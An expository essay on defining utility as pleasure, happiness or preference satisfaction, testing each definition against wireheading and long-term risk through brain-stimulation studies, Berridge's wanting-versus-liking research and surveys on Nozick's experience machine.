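# Defining utility as happiness or as preference satisfaction: wireheading, long-term risk and the alternatives

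## What do "utility", "happiness" and "preference" mean, and which two problems do they raise?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people ought to bring about as much well-being as they can, counting everyone's equally. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good in itself for a person. Pleasure and friendship are good in this way on most views, while money is good for what it buys. Utilitarians often call well-being "utility", but they disagree about what it is. Some say it is pleasant experience, some say it is satisfaction with life, and others say it is getting what one wants, or what one would want if one were better informed.

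Critics raise two objections to these definitions. The first is that some of them count a life as ideal if it consists of direct brain stimulation, or if someone has reduced the person's wants to fit the circumstances. The second is that some give no weight to dangers that have not yet caused harm. "Utility" has at least three meanings, and writers switch between them, so it helps to define the terms before weighing either objection.

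### Three meanings of "utility"

In plain English, "utility" means usefulness, as the philosopher John Broome points out in *Utility* (1991). The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. For Bentham, something is in a person's interest when it adds to the sum of his pleasures or reduces the sum of his pains, and a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. Later writers used "utility" for the effect rather than the tendency to produce it, so the word in Bentham's sense now usually means pleasure minus pain. In a later note, Bentham complained that "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had kept people from accepting his principle.

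Economists kept Bentham's meaning through the nineteenth century and then gradually replaced it. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is that pleasures and pains are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when comparing one person's with another's, while anyone can observe what people choose. In modern economics, utility is a number that represents a ranking: one option has more utility for a person than another exactly when the person prefers it. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. Ann maximises her utility by definition, whatever she prefers and for whatever reason. If she would rather give her dinner away and go hungry than eat it, giving it away has more utility for her.

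Moral philosophers use "utility" to mean well-being, whatever well-being turns out to be. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome wishes they would stop, since "good" and "well-being" already have that meaning. He adds that economists have made matters worse by using "utility" in two senses. They use it for how well off people are when they write the value of a society as a function of its members' utilities, and for the numbers that represent a shopper's preference ranking when they explain what the shopper buys.

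"Happiness" also has several meanings. It can mean a short-lived mood, or contentment with one's life, which many psychologists measure with questionnaires. The classical utilitarians sometimes used it for the whole balance of good and bad in a life. In that sense, a person could be miserable most days and still have had a happy life, because of the other good things in it. Hedonists mean pleasant experience. Economists usually infer a person's "preferences" from their choices. Philosophers of well-being usually use the word for wants, including wants for the many things people never get the chance to choose.

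### From "she chose it" to "it made her happier"

An argument can fail because it switches between meanings of "utility". For example, someone might argue that a woman chose A over B, so A had more utility for her, so A made her happier. The first step is true by definition if "utility" means a number that represents her ranking, but the second needs "utility" to mean pleasure, and no single meaning guarantees both steps.

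In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the two quantities decision utility and experienced utility, and give an example where they differ. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters. The one on the left gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility, but the left one has lower experienced utility because it hurts him.

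People with ordinary memories make a milder version of the same mistake. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter gradually raised the temperature to 15°C. The longer trial involved more discomfort in total, yet 69 percent chose it when asked which trial to repeat. Twenty-one participants had felt the pain ease towards the end (from 8.5 to 4.4 on average, on a scale to 14), and 17 of them chose the longer trial. A second group of 37 chose in much the same way. The researchers' explanation is that people judge a past episode by its worst and last moments and pay little attention to its length. The episodes were short and artificial, so they do not show how often people choose the less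 comfortable option in ordinary life, but they do show that even people with normal memories sometimes choose it.

People can also choose what makes them less happy without making a mistake. In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, the economist David Friedman asks whether, if you were going to die in six months, you would be better off with several months' warning or none. Most people would find those months of knowing very unpleasant, so if utility is a pleasant state of mind, no warning is better. Friedman thinks many would still choose the warning, because they have things to say to their children and affairs to put in order. They might predict correctly how bad those months would feel, whereas the cold-water subjects misremembered what they had felt.

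### Utility under uncertainty

There is a more technical version of the economist's number, and it tempts people to read it as a measure of well-being because it seems to record *how much* better one thing is than another. It comes from work that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their conditions on those preferences are, roughly, that the person can rank any two lotteries, that the rankings never run in a circle, that no outcome is so good or bad as to swamp every probability, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. If someone's preferences meet the conditions, there is a function u that gives each outcome x a number such that the person prefers whichever lottery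 has the higher expected utility:

U(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the lottery p gives to x.

We can assign utilities to three outcomes by giving Ann's favourite the value 1 and her least favourite the value 0, then finding the gamble between those two that she considers exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. If that gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the middle outcome gets 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because if u represents her preferences, so does any function a · u + b with a positive. The ratio between differences is the same on every such scale, so the step from worst to middle is always 0.7/0.3 times the step from middle to best.

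Broome shows that the first step need not also be more than twice as large in well-being. In one of his examples, the goodness of a day for Ann is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. She can have one hour for certain, or a coin-toss between two hours and none, which also averages one hour. But Ann dislikes risk, and her preferences fit a utility equal to the square root of the hours. The certain hour then has a utility of 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of half of √2, about 0.71. She maximises expected utility by taking the certain hour, but her utility numbers are not proportional to her good, because they combine how good the outcomes are for her with how she feels about gambling. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already warned in 1951 that one could square the whole utility scale, describe someone as maximising the expected square root of the new number,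 and predict the same behaviour. In Arrow's view, the original scale is convenient for describing choices but has no special standing in ethics.

Other economists, most notably John Harsanyi, took the numbers to measure well-being and used them to defend utilitarianism. Broome thinks Harsanyi was misled by the word "utility", though he grants that Harsanyi's own theorems offer a better argument than the one Harsanyi gave. Greaves is more sympathetic in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before the 1940s nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another, so Harsanyi had no exact older quantity to confuse with his own and was free to propose a definition.

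She may be right about that, but her argument concerns only the scale. It starts from a ranking of what is better and worse *for the person*, which the mathematics cannot supply. The theorem assigns numbers to Ann's preferences even if they come from a bad memory or a craving.

### Three families of theory

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually distinguished three families of theories about what makes one life better than another for the person living it.

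Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse for the person living it. They define pleasure broadly, to include the enjoyment of reading a novel or helping a friend as well as that of eating. Bentham held that a pleasure's value depends only on its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill added quality, and critics have asked ever since whether being nobler makes a pleasure better *as a pleasure*. Hedonism is appealing because the main thing wrong with agony is how it feels, and it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoyed any of it. It is the best-known mental-state theory, meaning that it treats two lives that feel the same from the inside as equally good for the people living them.

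On a preference theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. They must actually get it, not just feel that they have. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) uses the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest, not merely to believe it. Preference theorists disagree about which wants count. If only present wants count, then a boy who is furious with his mother and wants to shoot himself to spite her would do best to shoot himself, which is hard to accept. Most versions therefore count wants over a whole life, and some give priority to wants about how that life should go overall. Life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, fits a preference theory if it is treated as a summary of such wants. Another version counts informed preferences, meaning what a person would want with full information and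 clear reasoning. This version can handle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a young monk, raised in a monastery, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. One objection to all these versions is that people want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing, rather than the reverse.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and pleasure can be on the list too. Some of these theorists think the items share a feature, such as developing human nature, while others see no need for one. Critics object that the theory is high-handed, since it implies that a person could be better off for having things she doesn't care about. It was still the most popular view in a 2020 survey of philosophers. *Philosophers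 on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 53 percent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards an objective list, compared with 19 percent for desire satisfaction and 13 percent for hedonism or a similar view. Respondents could pick more than one answer.

### What a definition leaves open

Each of these theories supplies only one part of utilitarianism, an account of well-being. Greaves divides the textbook version into an account of well-being (hedonism), a rule for getting from individuals' well-being to the goodness of an outcome (add it up), and a rule about what to do (produce the best outcome). Since people seldom know what their actions will lead to, utilitarians usually choose the action with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. One can accept any of these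 parts without the others. A hedonist might care only about herself, or might give more weight to a gain for a miserable person than to an equal gain for a contented one.

Critics often blame one part of a theory for a fault in another. Suppose a city closes a hospital ward to pay for fireworks because a million people will each get a minute's delight. The fault is in letting many small benefits outweigh a few large ones, not in hedonism. An official who added up satisfied preferences could reach the same decision, since the million people also wanted to see the fireworks.

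Adding utility across time raises the questions of whether a life that begins badly and improves is better than one that runs the other way, if the total is the same, and whether a harm should count for less because it comes later. Economists often apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which later benefits and harms shrink in the calculation. At 5 percent a year, a harm a century away counts for less than a hundredth of the same harm today. Using that rate will lead anyone to neglect the far future, whether they are a hedonist, a preference theorist or a believer in objective lists.

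The decision rule matters most when there is danger. Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding this year. An account of well-being determines how bad the explosion would be for the people nearby, and the expected-value rule weighs that harm by its probability, which gives a reason to act now. So a hedonist can have good reason to send in an inspector even though nobody near the plant feels any worse yet.

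### The two problems

The following sections test each definition against two problems. The first is wireheading, which means producing the inner signal of success, such as pleasure, directly instead of through the events that normally cause it. The name comes from experiments in which researchers stimulated the brains of animals and people through electrodes. If well-being is pleasure, and a life with an electrode contains more pleasure than any other, then that life is the best one. Most people find that conclusion repellent. They react similarly to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while their bodies float in a tank.

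The same objection applies to wants. A woman who wants to write a novel can write one, or she can replace that want with one that is easier to satisfy. The Happier Lives Institute reports a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Plant that if only the wants people choose for themselves count, people can make their lives go as well as possible by choosing wants that are trivially easy to meet, such as the wish to have hair, or not to have it. Preference manipulation means changing a person's wants in a way that raises their score without giving them anything they already wanted, whether they make the change or someone else does.

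Some people are not repelled by wireheading. *My main problem with utilitarianism*, a post on an internet discussion forum, observes that giving people more of what they want seems to make them very little happier, and proposes altering the brain so that they are happy with what they have. Several people replied that the post had confused happiness with what people care about. One wrote that somebody who hates torture gets more of what he cares about when a stranger escapes it, even if he never hears of it and feels no different. But another, asked whether he wanted to be a wirehead, said that he did, very much. So the objection needs two premises, that the definition really does rank the altered life highest and that this ranking is wrong, and some people deny the second.

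The long-term-risk problem is that a definition of utility may give too little weight, or none, to future dangers. It takes three forms, all of which can be illustrated by a town below a cracked dam. One form arises when how people feel now is used to measure how well the town is doing. If the townspeople report a pleasant evening, the town's score is high, and it would be just as high if the dam were going to burst in the spring.

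Suppose instead that utility is the satisfaction of the wants people have now, and that the townspeople know about the crack. They may still prefer lower taxes this year to a sound dam in thirty years. Kahneman and colleagues observe that immediate outcomes matter more than distant ones to a person making a choice, and that discounting favours actions with benefits now and drawbacks later. Many of the people who would drown in thirty years are not yet born, so they have no wants to satisfy or frustrate today.

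Now suppose that nobody ever learns of the crack, and the dam holds until the town replaces it decades later for an unrelated reason. The townspeople's experiences were the same as they would have been below a sound dam, so on any mental-state theory their lives went just as well. Hedonists can accept this, since part of the case for their view is that what a person never experiences cannot affect how well that person's life goes. Others will feel that living below a dam that could have given way on any night was bad for the townspeople. Under an expected-value rule, an engineer who knew of the crack should have mended it, but a decision rule cannot settle whether the townspeople were worse off, which is a question about well-being.

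## Is a wireheaded person happy?

The wireheading objection assumes that an electrode in the right part of the brain would give someone more pleasure than any ordinary life. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart pictured such a person as a bald man with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time at the switch that controls them. Smart thought a pure hedonist would have to be satisfied with a whole society of such people.

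Smart took the idea from experiments on rats, and later research has made it doubtful that the rats were enjoying themselves. Even if the man at the switch enjoys himself, whether he is happy depends on which of at least four philosophical accounts of happiness we use.

### The rats and the patients

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the part of its open enclosure where it had received the last one (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then gave rats a lever to stimulate themselves. Each press sent current to the electrode for three hours, and for another thirty minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters recorded how many half-minute intervals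 contained at least one press. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes their conclusion that current in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, controlled the rats' behaviour perhaps more than any reward researchers had tried before. Rats did everything they could to avoid current in some other areas, and were indifferent to it in many.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a lever, enduring far more painful shocks to their feet than hungry rats would tolerate for food. Some electrodes had a less lasting effect. A rat with one in the septal area pressed 1,000 times when it had only an hour a day, but no more than 1,000 times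 when it had all 24 hours.

Olds wondered at first whether the pressing was just a compulsion brought on by being in a small box, so he made hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current, fell from over 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12. They evidently remembered what was at the end of the maze. Olds thought his experiments supported the old hedonistic view that animals pursue pleasure as well as avoid pain. But the maze results show only that the rats sought the current, which they could have done without enjoying it.

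People can say what they feel, but their reports do not settle the matter either. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. A later patient, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, pressed a button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. The BBC's *The science of addiction* says B-19 expressed no delight at all. Heath's report is first-hand, but he was using the current to try to make B-19, who was gay, desire women, and the treatment depended on the current being pleasant.

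*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, tampered with the device to make the current stronger, and kept using it despite several episodes of disturbed heartbeat. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back each time. In the last two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. They also called her response to the current pleasurable, so her compulsion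 involved some pleasure. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints part of the case history.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, tested and then rejected the idea that the brain produces pleasure by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger. He had believed it himself, as did most neuroscientists in the 1980s. Many of the electrodes that rats worked for also excited the brain's dopamine systems, so it seemed natural to conclude that the rats were feeling great pleasure.

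To do so he needed a sign of pleasure other than how hard a rat would work, so he used facial expressions. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats do much the same. If dopamine produced the pleasure of sugar, drugs that block dopamine should have reduced the lip-licking, but they had no effect on it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a more drastic experiment with rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips like any other rat when experimenters ran a sugar solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their expressions were not a fixed reflex.

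The opposite experiment is closer to wireheading. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that when he and his colleagues used an electrode to promote dopamine release, rats became intensely eager to eat, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of the food than before. He concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking", using quotation marks to mean brain processes that can occur without conscious feeling. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward, often triggered by a sight or sound associated with it, and in people it can work against what they think best. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They thought both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

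Other studies of people are consistent with the rat experiments. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want more of a food or drug, but not of how much they like it. L-DOPA, a Parkinson's medicine that raises dopamine, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure. Some newer Parkinson's medicines act directly on dopamine receptors. Berridge reports that at least 15 percent of patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively, apparently without enjoying these activities more than before.

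Berridge also describes two patients whose doctors had just switched on a newly implanted electrode. A woman talked so much that nobody could interrupt her, and with further stimulation she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. A man in Cologne said he had never visited the city's famous cathedral and planned to go very soon, and he went the next day. In both cases the current seems to have triggered a strong urge, which then became focused on particular people or a place.

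This suggests another explanation for the lever-pressing: each burst of current makes the animal want the next one, whether or not it likes either. Berridge thinks the electrodes may not have caused much pleasure. When experimenters gave rats the current without requiring them to press a lever, the rats began eating, drinking or mating, as one would expect if the current had increased their wanting. The woman with the thalamic electrode also fits Robinson and Berridge's description of addiction, in which people have intense urges despite a sincere wish to stop.

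A wireheaded person may still feel pleasure. Berridge's electrode experiment measured how rats reacted to food, so it showed that the current does not make food taste better, but not whether the current itself feels good. Some patients have said that it does. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who became fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his electrode on and off. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), doubts that wanting and liking are as separate as Berridge believes. In his view, whatever makes something a reward makes an animal both work for it and feel good on getting it, which is an efficient arrangement for evolution to produce. That would explain why wanting and liking usually go together, but it does not by itself explain the rats that liked sugar and made no effort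 to get it.

### A device that produces liking

If wireheaded people are compelled to press a button that gives them little pleasure, a hedonist can agree that their lives are going badly. But critics can restate the objection with a device that does produce pleasure, and this reply doesn't answer that version.

Berridge's research suggests where to put it. He and his colleagues have found several "hedonic hotspots" in rats' brains, each about a cubic millimetre, where tiny injections of opioids or certain related substances double or triple the usual "liking" reactions to something sweet. The same injection just outside a hotspot makes a rat want more without liking it more. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports another hotspot.

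There is some evidence that opioids also affect the pleasure people report, which matters because a lip-licking rat may not be feeling anything. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of rewards such as money. The drug reduced their pleasure, especially in the erotic pictures. It also reduced activity in several parts of the brain when the reward arrived, but not while they were waiting for it.

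This is still far from a bliss machine. The injections increase a rat's liking for sugar, so the rat still needs the sugar. The hotspots also have to work together, since stimulating one has no effect on liking while another is suppressed. Hedonists therefore have good reason to advise against getting an electrode implanted today. But they cannot defend their theory by pointing to engineering problems, because a theory of what makes a life good also has to apply to lives that are not yet possible.

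Smart set aside practical difficulties, such as the possibility that people would lose interest in everything else and the human race would die out. He imagined a man who does his full share of work and comes home to a few hours of contented electrical stimulation, which is his greatest pleasure and has no ill effects. This man is a better test of hedonism than the woman with the thalamic electrode, and the accounts of happiness sometimes give different answers about the two.

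### Happiness as pleasure

Heathwood (2013) explains in *Hedonism* that, for a hedonist about happiness, to be happy over a period is to have more pleasure than pain during it. On this view, whether Smart's operator is happy depends on what pleasure is.

On the felt-quality theory, pleasure is a distinct feeling that people recognise when they have it but cannot analyse further. Bentham held this view, and so at times did his follower James Mill. In a passage quoted in Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), Mill wrote that a man knows the difference between a pleasant sensation and a painful one by feeling it, and that there is nothing more to say. The theory's main attraction is that pleasure seems to be good because of how it feels. In *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly when we feel it. On this theory,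 Smart's operator is happy provided that the current produces the right feeling. The woman had both erotic sensations and attacks of anxiety. Nobody measured which was greater, but by the last two years she was probably unhappy.

It is hard to find a feeling that all pleasures share. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for something that refined intellectual pleasures and coarse bodily ones have in common, and found only that people regard them as desirable. In *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002), David Sobel cites William Alston's further argument against treating enjoyment as a sensation. An intense sensation usually makes it hard to concentrate on anything else, but the more someone enjoys playing the piano, the easier it is to concentrate on playing.

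Shelly Kagan has suggested that pleasantness may be more like the volume of a sound. A bell and a car horn sound different, but each can be loud or soft, and we can rank them by loudness. Roger Crisp disagrees in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), because we can hear how loud two sounds are, but he thinks introspection reveals no such common property in pleasant experiences. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, report that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits. Brain scans don't settle the disagreement, though, because similar circuits might produce experiences that feel nothing alike.

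Sidgwick therefore defined pleasure by the attitude people take to it, as a feeling that they at least implicitly regard as desirable while they have it. Fred Feldman thinks the attitude is being pleased about something, such as a sensation or a piece of news. Heathwood thinks it is desire, so that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it for its own sake while having it. Besides the variety of pleasures, the main argument for attitude theories is that we can imagine a creature that has the supposed feeling of pleasure but is not at all attracted to it. It seems wrong to call this creature pleased. Smart's operator, however, likes what he feels and would not change places with anyone, so he is also happy according to attitude theories.

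The woman is a harder case, because she wanted the current so badly. Richard Brandt held that a pleasant experience is one that makes the person want it to continue. If that includes the kind of "wanting" dopamine produces, her compulsion was pleasure by definition, and whether she enjoyed it is not a separate question. An attitude theorist therefore needs a narrower idea of desire. Crisp argues that the person must want the experience itself rather than its continuation, since someone can enjoy a whiff of scent while knowing that more of it would be nauseating. He also argues that the desire must be a response to how the experience feels. In later work, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it attractive, and counts only attraction as the desire that makes an experience pleasant.

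On these narrower versions, the woman's urge to turn the dial did not amount to enjoyment. She felt pleasure when the sensations themselves attracted her, and perhaps none when she was merely driven to continue. Gilbert Ryle suggested that to enjoy yourself is to be doing what you want to be doing and not to want to be doing anything else. Someone who begs others to keep the device away from her does not meet that condition.

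### Happiness as an emotional condition or as satisfaction with life

Daniel Haybron argues in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008) that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, and that counting pleasures is the wrong way to find out whether someone is happy. Many pleasures, such as that of eating a cracker, don't affect a person's mood, and a depressed person can have many of them in a day without being any happier at the end of it. On Haybron's view, happiness includes moods, deeper emotions and a tendency to be in good moods rather than bad ones, so its opposite is depression or anxiety rather than pain. Because it includes this tendency, knowing that people are happy helps us predict how they will react to tomorrow's news, whereas a record of their past pleasures might not.

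On this account, the woman was unhappy, however many erotic sensations she had. Whether Smart's operator is happy depends on how much the current changes. If it gives him only the bodily pleasures of sex and food, he could have them every evening and still be anxious or low. If it changes his whole emotional condition, leaving him calm, cheerful and absorbed in what he does, then he is happy.

Some of Heath's patients fall between these two cases. According to Scientific American, people who were almost catatonic with despair smiled, talked and giggled while the current was on, and their symptoms returned when it stopped. The current improved their mood but did not give them a lasting tendency to be cheerful, though a device that never switched off might.

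Wayne Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) describes happiness as satisfaction with one's life, which involves both judging that it is going well by one's own standards and feeling fulfilled by it. The argument for this view is that people differ in how much they care about pleasure, so adding up their pleasant and unpleasant moments would not show how happy they are. A scholar with constant back pain may be very happy with her life because her work matters more to her than the pain, while someone who has had an enjoyable year may look back and feel that he wasted it.

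The woman does not seem to have been satisfied with her life, since she repeatedly asked for protection from her own device. Smart's operator is satisfied with his, but he could not be if he were unable to think about it. A rat pressing a lever presumably has no opinion of how its life is going, and neither would a person too absorbed in the stimulation to consider the question. Such a person could feel great pleasure and be neither happy nor unhappy in Sumner's sense.

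### Why the word "happy" does not settle the matter

Many people will still hesitate to call Smart's operator happy. Smart explains this by saying that the word "happy" partly expresses approval. To call someone happy is, among other things, to be content at the prospect of being in that state oneself. We may know that we would be perfectly contented as electrode operators from tomorrow onwards, and still dislike the idea now, because what we want now is to write a book or get into a cricket team. Smart compares this with a frightening cable-car ride up a mountain. He knew when he bought the ticket that he would soon wish he hadn't, but he would have been annoyed if someone had refused to sell it to him. He adds that approval is not enough, because it would be absurd to call someone happy who was in constant pain.

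If Smart is right, hedonists gain nothing by refusing to call the operator happy, because their theory of well-being is about pleasure and Smart has no doubt that the man is contented and enjoying himself. Utilitarians could instead define utility as happiness in Haybron's sense, a good emotional condition, or in Sumner's, a feeling of satisfaction with life. Both are states of mind, so in principle a device could produce them too, by lifting people's moods or making them satisfied with whatever lives they had. Sumner tries to avoid this by adding that satisfaction counts towards well-being only if it is properly informed and the person's own.

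A hedonist can also accept that the operator's life is the best one for him and try to explain why people recoil from it. Perhaps they are making a moral judgement about a man who spends his life on his own pleasure and does nothing for anyone else. Sobel replies that even people who are used to separating moral worth from what is good for the person think there are better lives to lead. Smart's example supports Sobel, because the operator has already done a full day's work before he sits down at the switch.

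## What do refusals to enter the experience machine show?

Smart's operator has the same few bodily pleasures every evening, so people may pity him simply because he is missing so many other pleasures. The experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), avoids this complaint because it can also provide the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected his readers to refuse it, and concluded that things matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

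For decades most philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, names 28 who wrote as if it did, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) still presents the machine as an argument against the theory. But since 2010 researchers have put the case to students and the public, and the answers depend heavily on details that were not supposed to matter.

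### From refusal to well-being

In Nozick's original version, neuropsychologists produce the experiences through electrodes attached to the brain. People choose two years of experiences in advance, then come out and choose again. While inside, they believe everything is really happening. Nozick asks readers to assume that the machine works and that other people can use one too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he changed the story so that people enter for life. He also said the question was whether this would be the very best life, not whether it would be better than being tortured.

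The simplest argument from the case is that reasonable people would enter the machine if hedonism were true, and they wouldn't, so it is false. But people can want things that are not good for them, and can fail to want things that are. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a more careful version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A life in the machine would feel much better from the inside than a life in reality.
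2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself, and not only for the pleasure it brings.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing is good or bad for people in itself except how their pleasures and pains feel.

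If all five are true, we have good reason to reject hedonism. Nozick stipulates the first, and the last follows from the definition of hedonism, so the dispute is about the other three. The argument applies equally to any other mental-state theory.

### How many people refuse, and why?

When Weijers gave Nozick's case to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter description, and 71 percent refused. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) describes an online survey of 140 American adults. Weijers told them that they had tried a machine before, that it had been unpredictable and varied, and that they had still felt as if they were making their own decisions. He then asked what would be the best thing to do *for themselves*, and 58 percent said that they should stay out.

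Some of those who refuse are imagining a worse machine than the one Nozick described. Philosophers call rejecting what a thought experiment asks us to assume "imaginative resistance". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study showed signs of it, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down or fail to deliver the promised bliss. Excluding these students, about three quarters of the rest still preferred reality. If the excluded students had all accepted the stipulations and chosen to enter, just over half of all the students would still have refused.

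It is not always clear when a refusal breaks the rules of the thought experiment. Weijers put another tenth of the refusals down to overactive imagination, including those of students who found the machine scary or unnatural. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out, so it seems unfair to treat that objection as a misunderstanding. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw worries instead about whether the same person would survive in the machine. An ordinary person would find it odd if he suddenly seemed to be rivalling Proust, so the machine would have to alter his mind considerably to convince him, and perhaps he would no longer be the same person. Nozick's story implies that he would be, but readers who cannot imagine surviving such a change may refuse because they think they would die, not because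 they object to being deceived.

Other people refuse because of what they would lose. In a second online survey, of 101 people, Weijers added to the scenario that all the participant's family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever the participant decided. This time only 32 percent said that they should stay out, which suggests that much of what people value in "reality" is the particular people in it. This does little to help hedonists, because the machine in both surveys supplied enhanced versions of those people, and being with them would have felt at least as good.

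Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that provides pleasant experiences, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent. One explanation is that people dislike tanks and electrodes. Another is that the pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world, as a stimulant drug does. Someone who refuses the machine because reality matters to him could still take the pill, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

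The pill is closer to Smart's electrodes than to Nozick's machine, but people's tolerance of it does not extend to every kind of wireheading. Kelly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every sentient being is attached to a device that gives a constant heroin-like high but no imaginary world. Only 5.3 percent thought this a good future that we should want to bring about. This does not show that such a life would be bad for the person living it, because the other students may have been making a moral judgement about what should happen to everyone, or picturing the high as boring or disgusting.

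### People who are already in the machine

If people refuse the machine because reality matters to them, they should want to leave if they learn they are already inside. Adam Kolber suggested this test in 1994, and de Brigard ran it in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). Students imagined learning from a reliable source that they had been living in a machine and could leave it for a different life in reality. He tested several versions of the story, each with 24 students.

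In one version, the real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, and only three students chose it. In another, it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and half chose it. The students who turned down Monaco gave up contact with reality and apparently a more enjoyable life as well, so neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains their choice. De Brigard thinks they did not want to abandon the life they had known.

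Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, for filling in a survey. They could then swap it for the other at no cost. If which one they already had made no difference, about half should have swapped, but only about 10 percent did. Electricity customers also tended to keep what they had when researchers offered them six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of those with a reliable but expensive supply chose to keep it, and so did about 60 percent of those with a cheap but unreliable one.

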